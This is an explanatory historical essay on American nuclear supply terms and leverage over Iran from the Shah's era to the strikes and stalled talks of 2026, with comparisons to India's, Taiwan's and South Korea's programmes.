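The main dispute was about an American consent right, which officials usually called a veto, over whether and where Iran could reprocess American-supplied fuel. Earlier agreements had normally let the buyer reprocess once both governments agreed that safeguards would work at the plant. After India made its bomb with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, American officials no longer thought that treaty membership and inspections were enough. They also hoped to make Iran's agreement a model for others.

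Etemad argued that Iran was entitled to the whole fuel cycle, including reprocessing, because it had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards. The American study supported much of his case. During the treaty negotiations, US officials had indicated that treaty members would get better treatment than non-members and could reprocess under safeguards. Washington was now asking more of Iran than it had asked of some countries that refused to sign. It had proposed still harsher terms only to Israel and Egypt, where it wanted no local reprocessing.

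Members of Congress, however, were alarmed by India's test and resented the Shah's oil prices, so an agreement without a veto would probably have failed there. The study set out five options, ranging from keeping the veto to treating Iran like most other customers. Under one compromise, the United States would approve reprocessing in advance if Iran agreed to treat the plant as though America had supplied it. American safeguards would then apply if the IAEA's ended. The study acknowledged that if Iran left the NPT, it might also repudiate its promises to the United States. The same objection applies to the safeguards and consent rights that the two sides later agreed on.

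President Ford chose to keep the veto over reprocessing, and Kissinger passed on the decision in *National Security Decision Memorandum 292* in April 1975. The United States would look more favourably on reprocessing if Iran built a multinational plant. As a fallback, US negotiators could promise approval for such a plant in Iran, provided that the country supplying the technology participated fully. The Americans hoped that foreign partners would notice any diversion of plutonium. Helms also thought that a say in managing the plant would give the United States a veto in practice without calling it one.

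In a magazine interview that autumn, the Shah called the American conditions incompatible with Iran's sovereignty and said the French and Germans would never dream of asking for them. Ford then sent a delegation under Robert Seamans, head of the government's energy research agency. Seamans told the president in *Next Steps in Our Negotiation of a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* that the Shah read Ford's letter in February 1976 and asked, "what more do you want me to do?" Iran had signed the treaty, the Shah said, and could never build enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union. He was willing to consider a joint plant and to consult Washington before building anything. He also said Iran wanted Westinghouse-type reactors. Seamans concluded that the Shah would not accept an ultimate American veto.

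By April, as Scowcroft, in *Negotiation of a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, advised Ford, insisting on the multinational plant seemed pointless. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, also pointed out that the deadlock was holding up Iranian investment in the American enrichment plant. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 324* (1976) set out a new sequence:

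- Iran would first try to establish a plant with one or more partners, possibly including Pakistan.
- If it failed, the United States could take the plutonium itself, by buying back the used fuel or exchanging it for fresh fuel.
- If Washington declined to do so, Iran could reprocess in its own plant, as long as the United States was satisfied with the IAEA safeguards and could add American technical staff.

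This gave Iran a route to a national plant, but Kissinger did not intend Iran ever to use it. After he met the Shah in August 1976, State Department papers recorded his view that Washington would always exercise the buy-back option, leaving Iran with a right to reprocess only in theory. The Iranians worried that they might sell used fuel cheaply and see its value rise later. In *Nuclear Negotiations for Iran*, a memorandum to Kissinger, his deputy Robinson (1976) thought the United States could afford to cover that risk. Used fuel had no commercial value as long as reprocessing cost more than the recovered uranium and plutonium were worth.

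Etemad's counterproposal in July had been much tougher. It rejected the veto, gave Iran control of any reprocessing plant and left the United States with minority voting rights. But in the August talks he conceded that Iran cared most about an assured supply of fuel. Washington had trouble offering that because each shipment needed its own licence, which gave the United States leverage but also made it a less attractive supplier.

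West Germany, meanwhile, had offered Iran looser terms. Its agreement of July 1976 came with a confidential letter in which the two governments envisaged jointly building and running a reprocessing plant, under safeguards and open to other countries. Kissinger told the German ambassador that the United States did not approve. West Germany could reply that it had broken no rule, not even the guidelines of the new Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states agree on non-binding conditions for nuclear exports. German and Iranian officials also said that there would be no plant for 10 to 15 years. Britain then copied the approach, with officials planning to offer reprocessing services without promising the technology or ruling it out.

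### Carter's terms and the 1978 text

In February 1977, shortly after Jimmy Carter took office, Etemad announced that Iran had given up the idea of a national reprocessing plant. But scientists from the US laboratory at Oak Ridge had just heard about plans for a nuclear technology centre at Isfahan with a large shielded laboratory, and advised that it "bears watching". When the Shah repeated the promise in June, a Pentagon official expressed disbelief by drawing a small bull beside the words in the cable.

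Carter took a harder line than Ford and applied it at home as well. On 7 April 1977 he postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow. At a nuclear conference that Iran was hosting in Persepolis, delegates from developing countries resented the announcement as another American decision over which they had no say. But the policy weakened the Shah's complaint that Washington was singling Iran out.

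The remaining problem was how to guarantee Iran equal treatment. Carter and the Shah agreed around New Year 1978 that Iran would have most-favoured-nation status, meaning terms as good as any other partner's. Negotiators initialled the agreement on 11 July. *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation with Iran* (Shea, 1978), a paper for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reproduces the text and the accompanying diplomatic notes.

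The text would have allowed Iran to buy American reactors and enough low-enriched fuel for 10,000 megawatts, plus its share of the output from any American enrichment plant in which it invested. It excluded enrichment and reprocessing technology unless the two sides amended the agreement. Iran would have needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel or enrich American uranium further. It could have stored used fuel at home or in the United States, or sent it abroad for reprocessing under arrangements that both governments accepted. The text no longer included buy-back in its 1976 form.

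On several points Washington obtained more than the minimum that Congress had written into law that March. It could demand its goods back if Iran broke any of the main controls or materially violated IAEA safeguards, not only after a nuclear test or an end to safeguards. It would have had to pay fair market value for any goods it took back. American inspectors could also enter Iranian sites if IAEA safeguards no longer met American requirements. The agreement was to run 15 years, but the main controls would last as long as Iran held usable American material or equipment.

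In exchange, the United States accepted a most-favoured-nation clause. If it later let another country reprocess American fuel to manage its used fuel, it would have to approve reprocessing in Britain or France for comparable Iranian needs. Shea's staff saw that this could limit American policy far beyond Iran. Japan, for example, had asked for permission to reprocess on what the staff considered purely political grounds, since it still had room to store its used fuel. Approving that request might now give Iran a claim to similar treatment. The staff accepted the clause because Iran would have little used fuel before the late 1980s, but advised against repeating it unless absolutely necessary.

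### Did American caution work?

The case for American caution is that when the revolution came, Iran had no American power reactors, no American fuel for them and no plutonium from either. The Shah had also accepted a veto that Seamans thought he would reject. France had announced an embargo on exports of reprocessing plants in late 1976, although it did not cover the technology itself, and Germany had not fulfilled its promise.

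The United States had aimed to sell Iran reactors under strict terms, but the length of the talks did more than the terms to keep American reactors out of the country. If the Shah had accepted the veto in 1975, American companies might well have been building by 1979. Even then, Iran would probably have had little plutonium from American reactors, judging by Bushehr, which was not due for completion until 1981. Nobody can tell whether a revolutionary government would have respected the controls.

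The Shah may also have given up fairly little, despite the long argument. He had said that Iran would have no interest in reprocessing for about ten years, so *D*, his loss from giving way, was fairly low. He also relied on the United States for weapons and for support against the Soviet Union and Iraq, so the prospect of American reactors does not fully explain his concession.

Critics inside the US government feared that strict terms would backfire, and the 1975 study warned that they could push Iran towards "less cautious suppliers". Milani reports that Pentagon officials wanted to accept the Shah's demands before the dispute damaged other parts of the relationship. The Defense Department seems to have been divided or to have changed its position, because Scowcroft's memorandum of April 1976 describes it as the agency that still preferred to insist on a shared plant. The 1975 warning was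 partly right. The deadlock kept American companies out while their competitors built, and it made European terms look more generous, although Washington did not cause Iran's first European orders.

American controls applied to very little of Iran's nuclear program. State Department officials had noted in March 1976 that their proposals would not determine how Iran reprocessed fuel from other suppliers. By 1978 the United States had negotiated strict terms for American reactors, but none had been built. The four reactors under construction in Iran came from countries that had set less strict terms.

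In the late summer of 1978 Etemad resigned, the Iranian government cut its investment programmes, and the embassy reported that nuclear work had stopped except at the four reactor sites. Iranian officials assured Westinghouse that the agreement would survive, but neither government signed it. It would have extended the new consent rights and the right of return to everything the United States had supplied since 1957, including the Tehran research reactor and its highly enriched fuel. The stricter terms therefore never applied to that reactor, the only one the United States had delivered.

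## What lasted after Iran's revolution

The revolutionaries who took power in February 1979 lost interest in the Shah's nuclear programme before any supplier cut it off. According to Vaez and Sadjadpour in *Iran Nuke Odyssey 2*, they saw it as a costly Western imposition on a country rich in oil. Estimates for the Bushehr nuclear plant ran from $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with about $300 for a gas-fired power station. The Three Mile Island accident in the United States that March added doubts about safety.

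So for a few years nobody had nuclear leverage over Iran. By the mid-1980s it was at war with Iraq and short of electricity, and it began to revive its nuclear programme.

### Bushehr's second supplier

When work at Bushehr stopped early in 1979, the German company Kraftwerk Union had nearly completed the first reactor and was about halfway through the second. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, Iran had paid about $3 billion before it withheld further payments. The company formally withdrew on 31 July, according to PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010). The French lost less, because Framatome had only just started building at Darkhovin when Iran cancelled the contract in April. Framatome kept the components and used them in two reactors that began generating in 1985 at Gravelines in northern France.

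German engineers returned in February 1984 to study whether they could complete Bushehr. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site the next month and continued to attack it until 1988. The German government would not let the work resume during the war, and it still refused afterward under American pressure.

Iran eventually turned to Russia, which agreed in January 1995 to complete the first reactor at Bushehr. Russian engineers had to fit a reactor of their own design into a building meant for a German one, and the plant did not supply the grid until September 2011. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013) calculate in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* that Bushehr had by then taken nearly four decades and cost almost $11 billion.

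The unfinished buildings gave Germany no influence over Iran's new government. Germany could refuse to complete them, but that only delayed Iran until it found another builder. Russia then took over the continuing role that Germany had given up. It supplies the fuel, and a 2005 agreement requires Iran to return the used fuel once it has cooled, which would prevent Iran from keeping the plutonium in it.

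Russian specialists also help to run the plant. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, evacuated hundreds of them during the war of 2026. Only 25 were at the site in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). By November Rosatom planned to have 300 there, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026).

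### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

The United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran research reactor after the revolution. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, it had delivered hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material by remote control) and 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The reactor, the hot cells and the fuel all stayed in Iran. The cut-off was part of a general break in relations and was not tied to any nuclear demand that Iran could have met, so it is poor evidence of what a threat tied to a specific demand might have achieved.

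Iran found a replacement supplier within a decade. In May 1987, after 18 months of talks, Argentina agreed to supply a new core for $5.5 million. The Argentine company INVAP converted the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under the 20 percent level at which the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched.

The fuel contract relied on commitments the Shah's government had made. The IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement of 9 December 1988* (1990), which Iran and Argentina signed with the agency, provided for 115.8 kilograms of uranium. It cites a 1967 agreement on the reactor and Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. Iran promised to use the fuel peacefully and under inspection for as long as any of it remained in the country. Argentina would have found the sale much harder to defend if the new government had renounced the Shah's treaty obligations.

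No other supplier followed Argentina. Albright (2009), in *Annual Future Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Requirements for the Tehran Research Reactor*, writes that Iran began using the Argentine fuel in about 1993 and ran the reactor at 3 megawatts instead of 5, partly because fuel was short. Other governments chose not to sell Iran fuel for this reactor, although the UN Security Council resolutions in force in 2009 allowed Iran to import it (Perkovich and Goldschmidt 2009).

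In 2009, with its Argentine fuel running low, Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. American officials saw a chance to get most of Iran's enriched uranium out of the country. According to a Belfer Center paper on the talks, the parties agreed in principle on 1 October that Iran would ship out most of its uranium enriched to 3.5 percent and receive finished fuel in return. Russia would enrich the uranium further, and France would make it into fuel. Press reports put the amount Iran would ship at 1,200 kilograms. Albright calculated that this would yield about 120 kilograms of reactor fuel, enough for 6 to 13 years at full power.

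Iran first accepted the exchange and then rejected it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor* recounts. The main obstacle was the order of delivery. Iran would have had to give up its uranium months before the fuel arrived, and it wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. President Ahmadinejad's rivals at home also attacked the deal. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself, saying the reactor needed fuel.

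Enriching uranium to 20 percent brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade material. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an operator has to remove about 965 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 20 percent uranium-235, but only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

The fuel shortage was real, but it does not explain how much Iran produced. By January 2014, when an interim agreement halted the work, Iran had made almost 450 kilograms of uranium gas at this level, containing about 300 kilograms of uranium. Albright's highest estimate of the reactor's needs was 18.4 kilograms a year, so Iran had made at least 16 years' supply. Selling Iran the fuel in time would have removed its public justification for the work, though perhaps not its wish for a larger stockpile.

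### The quarrel over Eurodif

Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif, the enrichment plant in France, as proof that they cannot depend on foreign fuel. The Shah had bought into it through Sofidif, a joint company that held a quarter of Eurodif's shares. According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, but it never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

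Iran had at first given up its claim to deliveries because Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, was not interested in nuclear power. The new government repudiated the Shah's contracts but wanted back the $1 billion he had lent. French companies sued for damages and tried to seize the loan repayments. French courts had to rule on the attempted seizure in a case published in a law-report series as *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021).

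The two sides settled at the end of 1991. The Arms Control Association puts Iran's reimbursement at $1.6 billion, including interest. The French companies also received compensation, partly from an export insurer, and Iran remained an indirect shareholder.

### The engineers and the centrifuges

Many of the Shah's nuclear staff emigrated after 1979, including Akbar Etemad, who had led the programme. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran survived, and in the mid-1980s the government invited exiled scientists to return. The research centre at Isfahan, which Oak Ridge scientists had wanted to monitor in 1977, opened in December 1984 with Chinese help. China supplied a small training reactor the next year.

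Ali Akbar Salehi received a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1977. He later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation twice. In 2015 he and Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a former MIT physics professor, negotiated the technical terms of Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers.

Some of the work at the American-supplied reactor was relevant to weapons. According to NTI, Iran carried out undeclared reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992 with uranium pellets it had irradiated there. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* adds that in 1988 Iran approved a project to make polonium-210 in the reactor. Polonium combined with beryllium can supply the neutrons that start the chain reaction in some bomb designs.

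This gave Iranian scientists useful practice, but the reactor was a poor source of bomb material. It could make at most 600 grams of plutonium a year, so Iran would have needed more than 13 years to make enough for one bomb.

Iran built up its stock of enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which no Western government had sold to the Shah. The design came from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home, used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology through a network of middlemen.

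According to Iran Watch, Iran launched its centrifuge programme in 1985. Two years later a middleman offered it a disassembled P-1 centrifuge, Pakistan's early model, along with production drawings, specifications for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran says it took only the drawings and some components. In the mid-1990s it bought parts for about 500 more P-1 machines and drawings of a more advanced model. Iran later installed thousands of copies of the P-1 at Natanz, its main enrichment site.

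| Part of the programme | Main foreign source | Did it begin under the Shah? |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran research reactor and hot cells | United States | Yes |
| Later fuel for that reactor | Argentina, then Iran's own production | No |
| Bushehr power reactor | West Germany, then Russia | Yes, but Russia completed it |
| Plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into gas for enrichment | Chinese designs | No |
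| Gas centrifuges | The Khan network | No |
| Trained staff | United States and Europe, later China and Russia | Partly |

### Did Western aid give Iran its weapons option?

For the most part, the West did not give Iran the equipment to build a bomb. The Shah's government bought some research on enriching uranium with lasers, starting in 1975, but it never led to a production plant. Bushehr has made plutonium, but Iran has no known plant that could separate it on a useful scale. Urenco's centrifuge designs were Western, but Khan had stolen them, and he sold them to Iran years after the Shah's fall, in a sale to which no American consent right applied.

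Trained people are a stronger example of what lasted after the revolution. Besides drawings, a centrifuge plant needs staff who can make precise parts, handle a corrosive gas and find out why machines break. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the same network as Iran, including parts for the more advanced model, but gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without a working plant. Iran had far more engineers and succeeded. Some of them had trained in the West under the Shah, and others learned from colleagues who had.

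Comparing Iran with Libya does not isolate the effect of nuclear aid, because Iran also had more universities, more industry and, after eight years of war with Iraq, a stronger motive. Even with its trained staff, Iran took about two decades to go from its first centrifuge work to enrichment at Natanz. The Shah's training programme probably shortened that work, but a country of Iran's size could have trained engineers without it.

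### What inspectors saw and what they missed

The 1957 agreement with the United States, last extended in 1969 for ten years, expired in 1979, the year of the revolution. However, Iran never left the NPT, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect on 15 May 1974, is still in force. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities under it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

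Standard safeguards check whether declared material is where the government says it is. Inspectors could therefore count the fuel at the Tehran reactor and still miss experiments with other uranium that Iran put into the reactor. They also missed 17 years of centrifuge work. Iran's purchases from the Khan network were secret, and inspectors had no general right to search for undeclared sites. In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly disclosed the construction at Natanz.

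Inspectors learned much more after the exposure. In 2003 they found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment and later attributed most of them to contaminated parts from Pakistan. That December Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, and applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006. Once Iran withdrew that access, inspectors could again vouch only for the places they were allowed to visit. According to NTI's *Tehran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)*, the IAEA's 2013 finding that no reprocessing was going on in Tehran covered only those places.

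Treaty membership did not stop Iran's secret nuclear work, but it gave other governments grounds to act once they knew of it. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions from December 2006. Russia and China voted for the sanctions, which they would have been very unlikely to do if Iran had broken only an old bilateral promise to the United States. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes how the IAEA continued its investigation for more than two decades, pausing only between 2015 and 2018.

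### What Washington still had

The United States had nothing left to withhold from Iran, so it pressed the countries that could still supply it. In 1992 Argentina's government stopped INVAP from shipping further nuclear equipment to Iran. In 1995 President Yeltsin agreed to drop a centrifuge plant that Russian officials had discussed with Iran, though he kept the Bushehr contract. In 1997 China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran apart from two small projects. In return, the United States brought into force an American-Chinese nuclear agreement that had been on hold since 1985.

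The United States' influence over Iran's nuclear suppliers depended on its relations with each one, so it had little effect on the Khan network. It also came too late in some cases. China had already handed over designs for the conversion plant at Isfahan, which Iranian engineers completed without Chinese help.

Sanctions hurt Iran far more than the loss of nuclear supplies. The United States and Europe sharply reduced its oil sales and its access to banks, especially from 2012. Vaez and Sadjadpour estimated in 2013 that the nuclear programme had cost Iran well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. In the earlier account of leverage, sanctions changed *V* from the value of reactor fuel to the value of Iran's trade with much of the world. That could plausibly exceed *D*, what Iran would lose by accepting limits on enrichment.

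The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it as gas. It had to cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000, remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and apply the Additional Protocol again. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

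Byrne and Burr compare the 2015 agreement, which has 159 pages, with the American draft of May 1978, which has 26. By 2015 Iran could already enrich uranium, which it could not do in the 1970s, so negotiators could only limit how much it enriched.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran first departed from the terms a year later. By 2020 Iran had announced that it would observe none of the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that made centrifuges. That April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes almost all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

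No better agreement followed the withdrawal, although its supporters had argued that stronger sanctions would bring one. They had also argued that the existing limits would expire. Sanctions give leverage when the recipient believes that refusing will bring penalties and that complying will bring lasting relief. After 2018 Iran had good reason to doubt that any relief would last.

### The strikes and the programme in late 2026

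On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, this time over undeclared material and sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. On 22 June the United States attacked three of the sites.

The bombing put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to an Institute for Science and International Security analysis reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute saw no identifiable way for Iran to make weapons-grade uranium at the plants that held them. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) adds that the strikes destroyed the plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, but says they were also a major blow to verification.

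In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Later that month a procedure in the 2015 agreement restored earlier UN resolutions, which require Iran to stop enriching uranium. In November the IAEA's board adopted a resolution asking for reports on Iran's compliance with the UN resolutions, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

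The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Later strikes hit the entrance buildings at Natanz, and the IAEA's satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In June, American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two sides later exchanged fire again, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

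Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the programme is left. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that the 60 percent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In June 2026, The Algemeiner reported in *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* that three months of war that year had not changed the agency's assessment much. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost the means to count them in 2021, before the bombing.

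Inspectors also never reached Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there, where Iran also stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance.

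Since the February strikes, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September. Iran insists that other inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also says it will meet its safeguards obligations again when conditions permit. The IAEA replies that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board on 19 November.

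Bomb damage alone does not explain why Bushehr is the exception. The Tehran reactor was also undamaged in the June 2025 strikes, yet inspectors have had no access to it since February 2026 and cannot tell whether anyone is reprocessing material in its hot cells. Bushehr depends on Russian fuel and staff, which gives Iran a reason to keep complying with inspections there. Iran may also have the least to hide at Bushehr.

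In November 2026, American and Iranian officials were negotiating through intermediaries over what should happen to Iran's enriched uranium. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that it would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, as Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported.

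## Threatening to cut off supply: India, Taiwan and South Korea

In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies to India, Taiwan and South Korea unless they met specific demands. None of the three had broken with Washington, unlike Iran, whose research reactor the United States stopped fuelling without asking for anything in return. South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant within months. Taiwan complied each time American officials caught it, then resumed its nuclear work in secret. India refused, kept its weapons programme and still eventually got a nuclear agreement.

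### India's research reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, mostly as foreign aid, and the United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons but absorbs few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS after its Canadian, Indian and American origins, started up near Bombay in 1960.

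India promised both suppliers that it would use their goods only for peaceful purposes. Neither contract specified whether an explosion could be peaceful or provided for inspections. India could also make its own fuel, and by the mid-1960s its engineers were separating plutonium in their own plant nearby.

The suppliers later tried to tighten the promise. In 1970 American officials told India that they would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, whatever its purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi with a similar warning in 1971, but she declined to discuss a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

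India's claim that its nuclear explosion was peaceful had some basis. The United States and the Soviet Union had both studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, and the NPT, which India had not joined, promises its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so a promise of peaceful use gave the suppliers very little protection.

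Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, which halted its work on a power reactor in Rajasthan. After two years of talks about stricter safeguards, it ended cooperation for good in May 1976. The cut-off delayed the Rajasthan reactor by several years, and India had to buy heavy water from the Soviet Union. But Indian engineers finished the reactor, copied the Canadian design in later plants and ran CIRUS without inspections until they closed it in 2010.

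### The fuel contract for Tarapur

Washington seemed to have a stronger position at Tarapur, north of Bombay, where the American company General Electric built two power reactors that started up in 1969. The reactors needed enriched uranium, which India could not make. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to sell India the fuel in return for India's commitment to buy all of the reactors' fuel from the United States until 1993 and accept safeguards on the plant. India could reprocess the used fuel only if both governments agreed that safeguards would work.

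American shipments to India continued after its 1974 test. The 1978 law required safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities, and it applied to existing contracts after a grace period of about two years. India had never agreed to such inspections, which would have opened its weapons work to the IAEA.

In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to license two fuel shipments to Tarapur, totaling 38 tons. President Carter overruled it because he wanted better relations with India after the Soviet Union's recent invasion of Afghanistan. Congress could stop the shipments only if both chambers voted against them. The House did so by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead.

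Carter's officials also feared that a refusal would free India from its own promises. India argued that it had accepted American fuel, inspections and limits on reprocessing in the 1963 agreement because the United States promised to keep the plant supplied, and that an American law passed 15 years later could not add a condition. By India's reasoning, the United States would breach the agreement if it refused to deliver, and under the general law of treaties a serious breach by one side allows the other to suspend its obligations. India could then buy fuel elsewhere, end the inspections and reprocess the used fuel.

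American critics replied that India had broken faith first by using American heavy water to make plutonium for an explosive. They had a good moral case, but the heavy water came under a separate contract, and India had kept its promises at Tarapur. The threat to stop fuel shipments therefore put at risk the controls on fuel that the United States had already delivered. A supplier has this problem whenever inspections depend on its continued deliveries. The United States has required perpetual safeguards since 1978 to try to avoid it.

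President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the immediate dispute in July 1982. The United States let France take over the fuel supply in order to preserve American controls under the 1963 agreement. Because that agreement stayed in force, India remained subject to inspections and neither government had to admit a breach.

The two governments never resolved the dispute over reprocessing. The United States would not agree that safeguards at India's reprocessing plant would be adequate, so the used fuel piled up in storage at Tarapur. When the agreement expired in 1993, India held that its obligations had ended, but American officials maintained that they still had consent rights. India nevertheless accepted new IAEA safeguards on Tarapur in 1994, because it still needed foreign fuel for the plant and no exporter was likely to sell it any without inspections.

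### The exporters' group and India's exemption

India's test led the main nuclear exporters to coordinate their terms. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975 as a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, members should export listed goods only under safeguards and with the buyer's promise not to use them in explosives, and should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

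France and West Germany would not make inspection of the buyer's whole nuclear programme a condition of sale, which left France free to supply Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted that condition in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. France stopped supplying India once the old agreement expired. China, which had not joined the group, sold India fuel in 1995. Russia did so in 2001, over the objections of most other members.

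The suppliers' joint embargo eventually hurt India. The country had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 fuel shortages had cut its reactors to about half their capacity. By then the United States had its own reason to end the embargo, because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China.

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and keep the other eight and its weapons sites outside them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 condition in September 2008, and Congress approved the American agreement within weeks. The approval law, which Kerr and Nikitin date to 8 October, also requires the president to keep Congress informed about talks on any new nuclear agreement.

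The earlier cutoff of American fuel for India's Tarapur reactors shaped the US-India nuclear agreement. The United States promised to help India build a fuel reserve large enough to last through any interruption. If supplies still stopped, the United States would convene friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA also mentions "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel stops, but doesn't define them. Critics feared that India might use the phrase to justify withdrawing reactors from inspection.

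These clauses raise *A*, the value of the best substitute, and so weaken any later American threat. India had learned to ask for them from an earlier cut-off.

### South Korea cancels a French plant

South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of the two army divisions it had stationed there in 1971. According to the History News Network, a secret report to Kissinger stated that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. That date was unrealistic because South Korea had no reactor that could make enough plutonium in time and no plant to separate it.

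South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company. American officials learned of the project before construction began and in 1975 asked Seoul to cancel it. The South Koreans at first refused, arguing that they had joined the NPT that April and that the plant would operate under safeguards.

Washington then held back about $250 million in loans and guarantees for South Korea's second power reactor. In December Ambassador Richard Sneider went further, asking whether South Korea was willing to risk its political and military partnership with the United States as well as its access to American technology. About 40,000 American troops were stationed in the country, and South Vietnam, another American ally, had fallen to communist forces that spring.

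South Korea could not easily turn to Canada instead. Canada was selling it a power reactor, but after India's nuclear test the Canadians were as worried as the Americans. According to the National Security Archive, Canadian officials feared that the reactor they had supplied to India would become a "Do-It-Yourself Bomb Kit". They tied the power reactor sale to South Korea's nonproliferation promises and dropped the idea of selling it a research reactor like India's.

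Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976. It lost little, since construction had not started and South Korea could still buy power reactors. Giving up the weapons programme was a larger concession, and Park suspended the programme only late that year, after the American defence secretary warned that continuing would put the whole relationship in question.

Some nuclear work continued on a small scale. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. It should have declared both experiments to the IAEA, though neither produced nearly enough material for a weapon.

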